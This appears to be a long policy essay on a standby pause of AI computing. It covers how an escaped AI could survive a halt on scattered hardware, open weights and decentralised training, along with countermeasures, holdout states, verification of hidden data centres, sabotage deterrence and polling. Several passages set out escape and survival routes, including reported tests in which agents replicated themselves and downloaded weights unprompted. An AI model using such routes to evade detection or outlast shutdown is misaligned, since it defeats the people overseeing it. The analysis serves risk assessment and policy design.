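Reliable counts of these machines are hard to find, so the next table uses invented round numbers. It assumes the AI gets control of 1% of each kind.

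| Hardware outside the halt | Machines or chips for each 1 TB copy | Copies of the 1 TB model | Copies of a small model that fits on one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million gaming cards with 24 GB | 54 | 930 | 50,000 |
| 100,000 data-centre chips with 80 GB, in small firms and universities | 16 | 62 | 1,000 |
| 1 million ordinary servers with 1.5 TB | 1 | 10,000 | At least 10,000 |

Most of the large copies would run very slowly. On gaming cards in 54 different homes, each token would have to pass through all 54 computers in turn. If every hop takes 50 milliseconds, one token takes 2.7 seconds and a 500-word page takes half an hour. The ordinary servers would be faster. Many large open models use only about a thirtieth of their weights for each token, so the processor reads about 32 GB from memory each time. At 500 GB a second, it could produce at most about 15 tokens a second, which is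 faster than a person types but enough for only one agent at a time.

So the escaped system in this example would have perhaps 11,000 useful agents, with one on each server and about 1,400 on the data-centre chips, assuming those chips support agents at the same rate as the older H200s. The chips left running after a 99% cut could support 590,000 agents even if they were all H200s. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because it mixes models of different sizes.

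The 1% is the least certain input. At 0.1% there would be about 1,100 agents, and at 10% about 110,000. The machine counts in the table could also easily be wrong by a factor of five. Criminals have infected computers on this scale before, but with much simpler software. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers in 2008 and 2009, and it needed only a little memory and no particular chip.

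An AI short of hardware might do better with a smaller model. Air and colleagues suggest that it could train one to imitate itself, or use one that someone else has built. In their tests, Qwen3.6-27B ran on a single data-centre chip, and with some compression it fits on a good gaming graphics card. The AI could run many more copies this way, but each would be much less capable than the original. A small copy also might not keep the original's goals, so an AI that cared about its goals might face the problem of aligning its copies.

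### Weights that anyone can download

Escape is unnecessary for a model whose developer has published the weights, because thousands of people may already have the file. Some of them would run it on purpose, pay for the electricity and fix it when it crashed, which would make every condition for its survival easier to meet.

Nobody can recall model weights that people have already downloaded. Download sites could remove the file, which would make it harder for new users to get, but copies on private drives would remain. The developer also cannot fix a dangerous flaw in those copies, because it no longer hosts the model. Barnett thinks authorities might still stop the spread if only a small group had received the weights, but they would struggle to confirm that nobody in the group had passed them on.

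In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested it. An agent that can download a public model doesn't need to smuggle anything out of a data centre to set up a helper elsewhere.

A halt could still prevent anyone from running huge numbers of copies of a released model by keeping it off industrial chips, but it would do little about a copy on a personal computer. The time it takes open models to match closed ones is therefore important. The UK AI Security Institute cites estimates of four to eight months for that gap in 2025. If the gap is still about that long, governments that decide a new closed model is too dangerous to run have less than a year before a similar model can be downloaded, unless the halt also stops the developers of open models.

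### Training a successor on scattered hardware

Running existing copies is much easier than training a better model. In ordinary training, chips exchange corrections to the weights after every step. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, calculate that one exchange over a home connection would take tens of minutes, whereas a data centre finishes the whole step in under a second.

Low-communication training gets around this by having the chips exchange less data, less often. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed record of what changed. Each participant then averages these records, updates its copy and continues training.

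The largest run of this kind is the subject of Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*. Participants joined and left freely, and trained for 30 steps between exchanges. They then sent only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096. Each change took 14 bits (2 for its size and 12 for its position) where an uncompressed one takes 32. This shrinks the message by a factor of

(4,096 ÷ 64) × (32 ÷ 14) ≈ 146.

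The model has 72 billion weights, so a full update would be 288 GB. Compression reduces this to about 2 GB, which takes under three minutes to send at 100 Mbit/s instead of more than six hours. Each participant keeps the changes it did not send and adds them to the next round, so little information is lost. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023.

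That is impressive engineering, but the run was small by frontier standards. At six operations for each weight and each token, its 1.1 trillion tokens took

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations.

The largest internet-based training run used about 2.4% of the compute commonly estimated for GPT-4. Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in 2025, the year before that run, took about a thousand times as much compute as the run did, or about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by common estimates. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey from June, identified no larger run on decentralised hardware and noted that nobody had specified how efficient the method was compared with a single data centre.

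Each participant in Covenant-72B also needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which a halt would switch off. Agora is a better guide to what an escaped system could do with the remaining hardware. Its 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards on ordinary internet connections, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. They reached 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with H100s, even though machines joined 669 times and left 607 times.

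The same calculation gives 2.6 × 10²² operations for the Agora run, or about 1/775 of GPT-4's training compute. If an escaped system controlled 50,000 such machines (1% of the gaming cards in the earlier example) and the method worked equally well at that size, it would need about seven months to match GPT-4's training compute and about 14 years to match Grok 4's. A pause of one or two years would end long before the system matched Grok 4's.

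Such a run would be hard to hide and fairly easy to disturb. In Lidin and colleagues' run, participants passed their updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company that could have closed the accounts. Agora used a single gatekeeper program to admit new machines. An AI could build a version without these weak points, but it would still need tens of thousands of computers to exchange data for months. In smaller experiments, Avraham and colleagues found that training suffered once fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging, though it recovered fully after the system dropped the failed ones. Raids would therefore have to be frequent to do lasting harm. Investigators who seized one computer would find only part of the model, because no participant holds all the weights.

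An escaped system could still improve somewhat. It already has a trained model, and training that model further in one skill takes far less compute than starting again. Improving the software around the model takes no training at all. Air and colleagues cite a finding that small open models with well-designed software can match frontier models at some cyberattack tasks. Better algorithms would also help, and Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. But that progress comes from an entire industry with plenty of chips for experiments, and a few thousand slow agents would presumably make much less.

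### Whether survival is enough

An escaped system with little compute should lose a contest with people if the outcome depends on compute. In the example above, it has about 2% as many agents as the authorities and everyone else could run after a 99% cut. It also runs slowly and can't overcome these disadvantages through training before the pause ends.

It may also be easier to find than it would be today. Air and colleagues list the signs that a replicating agent gives off, such as large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics chips and scanning of networks. At present these are easy to miss because AI companies move large models around all the time. During a halt there would be far fewer innocent transfers to sort through. (Gaming cards would be an exception, since a card that is working hard all evening looks perfectly normal.)

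The opposing view is that an escaped AI only has to survive the pause. Once the world's chips are running again, a copy that has stayed hidden for two years can spread to them, and people may be less vigilant by then. The Conficker worm is a discouraging precedent. Hundreds of thousands of computers still carried it years after security companies blocked the web addresses its makers could have used to control it, even though it lacked the intelligence to hide from people.

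A single copy of the system could do some kinds of harm, such as helping someone design a pathogen or persuading an official to end the pause early. Running slowly would matter little if the job took only a week.

The disagreement depends mostly on what the model can do. Barnett points out that some systems that can spread by themselves would still be far from able to cause large-scale harm. If a model like those in the 2026 tests survived a halt, it would probably be a nasty and persistent form of computer crime, but the halt would still have prevented most of the damage. A model that could design weapons, or do AI research as well as the best human researchers, would be dangerous as long as one copy remained. A pause would then give people time to find the copies and secure computers before switching them back on. They would have to use that time well, and they could never be sure they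 had found the last copy.

### Extreme countermeasures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States might do, alone and at short notice, to destroy a system that had already spread around the world. It considers only tools with global reach, leaving out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre.

The most drastic option is an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear weapons detonated at high altitude. The pulse induces high voltages in wires and can burn out connected electronics. But one explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 weapons, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Buildings also weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls, much like many data centres, reduces it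 about tenfold. The attack might therefore leave the chips working but destroy the power grid, which people would need at least as much as the AI would. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

Vermeer also looks at ways of shutting down the internet. The companies that run its main networks could stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States. Shutting down the root servers of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses looks more practical, because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would then fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean disabling more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, as well as satellites and private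 links.

Even a complete internet shutdown would only keep the AI from spreading and coordinating. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find them without internet access.

The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. Vermeer imagines "digital vermin", programs that would break into one computer after another, modify themselves to survive there, and use up the processing power the AI needs. He also imagines a "hunter/killer AI" that tracks down copies and deletes them. He thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, though still highly speculative. A hunter restrained enough to be safe might lose to an opponent with no restraints, but removing its restraints could turn it into a second rogue AI.

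According to Vermeer, the main advantage of an AI used to hunt a rogue AI would be access to whole data centres of computing power, while the rogue AI would have only what it could steal. A complete halt would remove that advantage. Governments that wanted to keep the option of using a hunter AI would have to exempt enough chips to run it and decide before the emergency which model they would trust with the job.

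## States that refuse to join or secretly defect

An escaped AI would be much more likely to survive a halt if one government left its data centres running. That government could also train a dangerous model while everyone else was stopped.

The deeper the cut, the more a state gains by refusing to join. The United States has about 72% of the compute shipped since 2022, and China has about 10%. If the United States cut its compute by 90% and China cut nothing, the American lead of seven to one would become a small deficit, with 7.2% of that compute running in the United States and 10% in China. After a 99% American cut, China would have about 14 times as much compute running as the United States. If China made the 90% cut and the United States cut nothing, the American lead would grow to 72 to one.

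### Why a state might carry on

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to halt or continue. The scores below are invented. A's score comes first, and higher is better. In the last column, both governments believe that if either state continues, there is a 20% chance of losing control of AI, which would lower each state's score by 100.

| Choices | Scores if the race is safe | Average scores with a 20% risk |
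|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| A halts, B continues | 0, 10 | −20, −12 |
| A continues, B halts | 10, 0 | −12, −20 |
| Both continue | 3, 3 | −17.6, −17.6 |

If the race is safe, A does better by continuing, whether B pauses (10 instead of 6) or continues (3 instead of 0). The same goes for B, so both continue and get 3 each, although they would get 6 each if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

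With the 20% risk, A wants to halt if B halts but continue if B continues. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will halt. Halting gives A an average of 6*p* − 20(1 − *p*) and continuing gives −12*p* − 17.6(1 − *p*), so halting is better if *p* is above about 12%, a threshold that rises as the risk gets smaller.

| Chance of catastrophe if anyone continues | How likely B must be to halt before A should |
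|---|---|
| 3% | A should continue even if B is certain to halt |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 28% |
| 20% | 12% |

The race might also be more dangerous with two states, because each would cut corners on safety to stay ahead. If the risk is 20% with one racer and 25% with two, A's expected payoff is −22.75 if it races and −20 if it halts, so A should halt even if it is sure that B won't.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, because neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a freeze it could not check. That is right if leaders think the race is fairly safe, but they need much less trust if both governments are badly frightened. If only one is frightened, the other will continue however good the inspections are. A government that wants a halt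 should therefore share its evidence of danger with its rivals, even if that reveals something about its own models.

### Four kinds of holdout

A state that openly refuses to join gives the others time to respond. They can count its chips, cut off its supplies and decide whether to go ahead without it, though they probably won't go ahead without China or the United States.

A state that secretly defects shuts down its known sites and keeps computing elsewhere. It can use fewer chips than a state that openly refuses to join, but its rivals stay halted because they believe it has halted too.

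A state might also comply fully with a pause and then withdraw early. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. A state with idle data centres could move much faster, since it might restart training within days.

Finally, a country with no AI industry of its own can host other people's computing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, explains that Chinese developers could rent American chips in overseas data centres until a new US rule closed the loophole. The rule also requires licences for five countries, mostly in South-East Asia, where the risk of diversion is high. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that American infrastructure also gives Chinese companies a platform to spread their models. During a halt,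 the building, the chips and the customer might belong to three different countries, and each government could say that one of the others should act.

### The draft agreement from MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for securing states' compliance. Written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it contains a draft treaty with commentary. The researchers want the treaty to last until people can build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. That makes it a standing halt rather than a standby one, but a standby pause would need many of the same mechanisms.

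The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would run the controls day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could tighten the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

The Council also approves "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites. If that approval requires consensus too, either founder could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting each country's own monitoring of the other, including with satellites and intelligence agencies.

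Limits on training depend on the number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

These limits are strict. Training GPT-4 took about 20 times as much computing as the ban allows, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. In the version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues justify the low limit by saying that nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and that better methods will produce more capable models from runs of the same size.

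To enforce the limits, governments would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and move every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this threshold would affect few individuals. At 16-bit precision and a third of their peak speed, sixteen H100s perform about 5.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size would take 22 days to reach 10²² operations and six years to reach 10²⁴. But somebody with a stolen model would want to train it further, and the cluster could pass the separate limit on further training in about seven months.

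Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the chips. The treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would help enforce the ban, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. People could keep using existing models.

In a separate essay, the MIRI Technical Governance Team explains that members would deny countries outside the agreement AI chips and the equipment to make them, and could ban imports of their AI services. Countries that joined would get access to the coalition's computers for approved uses, and poorer ones would get help with the costs. Members could arrest people who did banned research, even if they had moved to a country outside the agreement. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months, as long as the shorter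 version of Buterin's pause, helping to neutralise its large clusters. But a government that has decided to race may expel the inspectors instead.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be "technically sufficient if implemented today", but say that the political will is lacking. They also admit that it would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, risk leaking secrets through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian rule.

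Scher and colleagues' technical claim is plausible for the situation they had in mind in 2025, in which nobody had yet trained a catastrophically dangerous model. It applies much less well to the other situations a standby pause is meant to handle. Once such a model exists, governments have to control inference too, and Scher and colleagues admit that this would take more invasive measures than their draft contains. If governments waited for a model to misbehave, they would be using the treaty after its main assumption, that no such model exists, had failed.

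### How much compute a holdout would have

Estimates of the American lead over China range from five to one in AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* to nine to one in Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026). The writer Dan Wang puts it at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, even a ninefold lead equals only about 22 months of growth.

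Some of the difference may come from compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rhodium Group counts all the compute available to them and expects the ratio to peak at seven in 2027 if Washington lets them rent from American cloud companies. By 2030 it would fall to five, or to three if China also made many more of its own chips. Strict enforcement of export controls would raise the ratio to 12 in 2027. In 2030 it would be between five and 17, depending mostly on Chinese production.

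If Malaysia joined a halt, chips rented there would shut down, while Chinese chips in China would keep running for as long as the Chinese government wanted. So a China that depends on rented American compute would be a weaker holdout than its total compute suggests. This partly supports opponents of tighter controls, who warn that the controls push China towards self-reliance. But the controls also leave China with less compute in the meantime, and a pause might come before its chip industry catches up.

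China's domestic supply of AI chips is still small. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, and they think it is unlikely to catch up by 2030. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home. Other states that might refuse to join a pause therefore can't easily turn to Huawei for chips that Washington doesn't control.

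Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated in November 2026 that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. Together they have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, although the true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger.

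A 14-to-one lead in compute does not rule out a dangerous training run by the other side, because the compute such a run requires does not depend on how much anyone else has. Under the same assumptions as for the 99% cut, Horinger could match the compute used to train Grok 4 in about 107 days, or in two to eight months across the range of estimates. It would take about twice as long if the Huawei chips had to use 16-bit arithmetic. One known Chinese site could therefore train something like a 2025 frontier model well within a one-year pause.

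A state could also pool its compute. AI Futures Project notes that American and Chinese chips are both spread across many companies, and that DeepSeek has barely 1% of the world's total. In its scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute into one national project. Two-thirds of China's 11% share is about 7% of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 11% at the end of 2025, but only half of that went to R&D, so the Chinese project would have more compute for research than OpenAI did.

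Smuggling gives a holdout more chips and makes its total harder to count. It may have brought China over 450,000 advanced chips in 2024 and 2025. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* quotes a House committee chairman who said a $2.5 billion case would be the largest export-control violation in American history. At the 2025 price, $2.5 billion would buy up to 80,000 H100s, roughly another Horinger.

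American authorities have also been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, for supplying American AI compute to Chinese customers. Representative Gregory Meeks says Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath on 1 December that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China (EconoTimes, *Meeks Says NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Acknowledged Chip Diversion to China*, 2026). Huang had stated in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any. His defence is that Nvidia didn't know (Gioino, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, 2026). If so, a chip registry based on the manufacturer's sales records would have been wrong too.

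Smaller countries also matter, because about 18% of the compute shipped since 2022 went to countries other than the United States and China. A country with 1% of the world's 42 million H100-equivalents would have 420,000, as many as Buterin's 99% cut would leave running worldwide.

### When a rival would catch up

Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. If the American laboratories stopped for 12 to 24 months and a Chinese rival continued at its current pace, the rival would catch up before the pause ended.

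The time a rival would need to reach the paused frontier is its lag divided by its speed, where a speed of 1 is the frontier's pace before the pause. Chinese laboratories have roughly kept up that pace, but partly by learning from American models, and a pause would cut off the supply of new ones. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, and that this may make its research 1.9 times as fast. These figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute, and that a rival relying on its own research would move at 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53.

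| Rival's situation during the pause | Months to catch up from 6 behind | Months to catch up from 9 behind |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps up the frontier's old pace | 6 | 9 |
| Relies on its own research | 11 | 17 |
| The same, with half its compute | 16 | 24 |
| The same, with a tenth of its compute | 36 | 54 |
| Relies on its own research but pools four laboratories' compute | 6 | 9 |

A rival that starts six months behind and relies on its own research would catch up just before the end of a one-year pause. To prevent it from catching up within two years, the coalition would have to remove about 77% of its compute. For a rival nine months behind, removing about half would be enough. Export controls alone could not make either cut during a pause, because they block new chips but leave existing ones running. Pooling four laboratories' compute would double the rival's speed and cancel out the loss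 of American models to learn from.

These figures are rough. The square-root rule comes from a single estimate, and because AI now speeds up research, a month of work may produce more progress than it did last year. Theft would invalidate the figures, because a rival that had copied the leaders' weights would be level with them on the first day. Parrack warns that American laboratories are not on track to secure themselves against a foreign state. Catching up would also be most dangerous when the pause was most justified, because the rival would then be approaching the level of a model that had frightened its own developers.

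If the United States paused alone, Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they expect the next country to catch up in a couple of years. The two countries could therefore probably pause for a year without other countries' help, but a two-year pause would leave little margin.

### Finding hidden sites

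A state that secretly defects has to hide electricity use, heat, buildings, suppliers and people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts (MW), which should show up in a study of the grid. But a state might avoid the grid by generating its own power, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce that much.

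Cottier and Bye used satellite images of Horinger to estimate the computing equipment's power from the number and type of cooling units on the roofs. One group of buildings had so few cooling units that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Water vapour and the blur of turning fans showed which buildings were in use.

Secret data centres are easier to find when they are large. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. The paper divides enforcement into controlling known sites, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding hidden sites. It concludes that finding hidden sites would be the first of these to fail as the cluster size needed for dangerous AI shrinks. Supply records help, but hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.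 If governments tracked every new chip, they would have to search only once, for the chips that already existed.

A state cheating below 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2.4 years to match the computing behind Grok 4, which is longer than Buterin's pause. But the MIRI draft bans much more than satellites could catch. At 16-bit precision, the same chips could break its limit of 10²⁴ operations in under four days, and even 100 chips could break it in about a year.

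Underground sites are harder to identify, because sensors that detect digging may not distinguish a data centre from a bunker. The seabed is a less promising hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that power and cooling for 100,000 H100s would be manageable there, but maintenance would not. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, failures interrupted the run about every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and nobody could reach the sealed capsules to replug a cable. A running site's heat would be hard to detect except in shallow, calm water. The site would be most visible during construction and maintenance, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables it needs.

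*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking the suppliers of the other specialised parts a data centre needs. It also notes that a state which scattered its computing across many small sites would need many accomplices, any of whom might talk.

Published work estimates how much power, in megawatts, a secret data centre could use before it was detected, but not how long detection would take. Secret nuclear plants offer a rough guide. Iranian exiles exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, one or two years after construction began, and Western leaders announced the discovery of another at Fordow in 2009, two or three years after work started there. A search that took that long would outlast the pause. But a large data centre uses far more power than those plants did, so governments might find it sooner.

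The next table uses invented monthly chances of discovery. It assumes that each insider has a 0.2% chance of giving the site away in any month and that the methods work independently.

| Hidden site | Satellites and power | Supply records | Informants | Time to find half of such sites | Still hidden after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips, 200 staff | 20% | 10% | 33% | 1 month | Almost none |
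| 5,000 chips, 20 staff | 1% | 5% | 4% | 7 months | 29% |
| 100 chips, 2 staff | 0% | 1% | 0.4% | 4 years | 84% |

Splitting up a large project would make each site harder to find but might expose the project sooner than the table suggests. If a state put 50,000 chips in ten of the middle-sized sites, there would be a 64% chance that investigators found at least one in the first month. Finding one would be enough to prove that the state was cheating, but not to stop the other nine.

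### From sanctions to sabotage

Governments may respond slowly even after they detect cheating. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly put off restricting trade with Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from the Treasury Secretary and others. The department acted on 23 November 2026, after the affair became a public scandal. In a pause, governments would have to make that kind of decision about another state.

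In the MIRI plan, members start with diplomatic pressure, sanctions and visa bans. If a state keeps moving towards superintelligence, they escalate to cyberattacks, and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as precedents, but sanctions hurt North Korea badly without making it give up its bomb, and attackers had to sabotage Iran's programme repeatedly. Sanctions would work best if threatened in advance against countries that depend on American or Chinese trade. Against a state that has already decided to race, they would probably take longer to work than the pause would last.

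Sabotage can be faster. In the catch-up example, a rival six months behind needed about 11 months to catch up. Two attacks that each delayed it by three months would raise that to about 17 months, which is longer than a one-year pause but shorter than a two-year one. The attackers would also have to reach every important site, and the state would still have the model weights if it had kept copies elsewhere.

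In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to wreck the project, first by covertly interfering with training and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. The paper argues that great powers are already more or less in this position and should make it more stable, for instance by building data centres away from cities.

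Critics object that the line for triggering a strike is too blurred. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas a training run that will lead to superintelligence looks much like one that won't. Defenders reply that a threat can deter without a precise line, because leaders who are unsure where it lies will hold back. That may be true in calm times, but under pressure the same uncertainty could lead a government to strike a harmless project, or to gamble that nobody will dare to strike its own dangerous one.

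The threat also depends on finding the rival's compute, as Teague and colleagues note, so it gives every state a reason to bury and scatter its chips. That would make a later halt harder. Supporters can answer, probably rightly for the largest projects, that a frontier project is too big to hide completely and that spies have easier targets than chips, such as the developers' staff and email.

The most serious criticism is that attacks could escalate. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure how the other would respond to an attack on its most valuable data centres. Supporters point out that the attacks can start small and that an unrestrained race might lead to war anyway. But deniable attacks are also dangerous because it can be hard to establish who is responsible, as Teague and colleagues illustrate with the explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream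 gas pipelines in 2022. A government whose training run collapsed during an AI emergency might not know whether to blame a rival, an engineer or the model.

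## The political will to build the mechanism and use it

Governments will have to deal with holdouts only if they want a halt themselves. A halt would require two separate decisions from them. Before any crisis, they would have to agree to pay for registries, inspectors and chip locks that they hope never to need. If a crisis came, they would then have to switch off machines that their voters, investors and armed forces rely on.

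Building the mechanism is far cheaper than using it, but politicians get little credit for preparing. In 2009 the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. In a crisis everyone is paying attention, but politicians then have to accept the much higher cost of a pause.

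### What the 86% agreed to

American supporters of a shutdown law cite an AI Policy Institute poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June 2026. The institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems", with large majorities in both parties agreeing. When Ted Lieu introduced his AI Kill Switch Act in July, his office claimed in a press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that 86% of voters supported "this exact kind of guaranteed shutdown capability".

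That is an overstatement. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report on the poll, acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism. The question also didn't mention any cost or opposing argument. People tend to agree with statements in polls, and two similar statements about controlling AI got 84% and 82%. The respondents had signed up for online panels, so they may differ from voters in general in ways that the stated margin of error (4.2 points) doesn't capture. But the poll ended a day before the government's order against Fable 5 and weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so support may have grown since.

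The same voters were less enthusiastic when the institute gave them arguments on both sides, or a choice between two policies. Other pollsters have asked about a pause directly. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran a survey about the ban that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked about an immediate pause in its survey *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes how Gallup asked adults to choose between safety rules and speed.

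| Pollster and sample | Proposal | For | Against, or for the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| The same voters | Shared safety standards with other countries | 55% | 26% |
| The same voters | A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The same voters | The same ban, or mandatory safety measures | 21% | 66% |
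| Data for Progress, over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% |
| Future of Life Institute, US adults | An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe | 64% | – |
| Gallup, US adults | Keeping safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |

Support for the same temporary ban was 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative offered. CBS News' September 2026 poll, *Will AI harm humans?*, likewise found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

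Support for a company kill switch is therefore weak evidence of support for a global halt. Someone can want OpenAI to be able to stop a rogue model while expecting to keep using other companies' models. A global halt would take those models away too, and would require cooperation with China. Voters who reject even shared safety standards are unlikely to want a shared off switch, so support for building one is probably closer to 55% than to 86%. None of the questions in the table mentioned losing existing services for a year.

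Still, the public probably isn't the main obstacle to building a mechanism. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents the poll with the best sample, an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from a randomly recruited panel. In late September, 64% of them, including 54% of Republicans, thought AI was developing too quickly, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that about eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. In a Fox News poll reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), voters preferred caution to staying ahead of China by four to one. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a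 survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette in which 58% of registered voters opposed building superintelligence at all.

People are less sure whom to trust with the power to trigger a pause. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults in spring 2025 who should manage and operate increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who did choose, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership, although most of the sample also thought it important for the United States to lead in AI. This is mildly encouraging for Buterin's proposal that international bodies hold the keys.

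### Washington after the elections

The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill the old one hasn't passed by then lapses. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, so it probably won't become law this year. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, and having one from each party will help, but it would have to go through the whole legislative process again. Overriding a presidential veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

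Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI because he fears China would gain an advantage. He also seems to think that a dangerous AI can already be stopped, which would give him little reason to fund a pause mechanism. Axios quotes him as saying that we "always have something to stop them", and points out that no actual red button exists.

The AI Kill Switch Act has wide support partly because it requires so little. Lieu told CNBC, "We don't slow down how they build their models," according to his office's summary of the interview, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, thinks AI should keep advancing. Some of the bill's supporters would probably oppose a mechanism for stopping the whole industry. The bill also leaves out open-weight models, which a global pause would have to keep from running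 on industrial chips.

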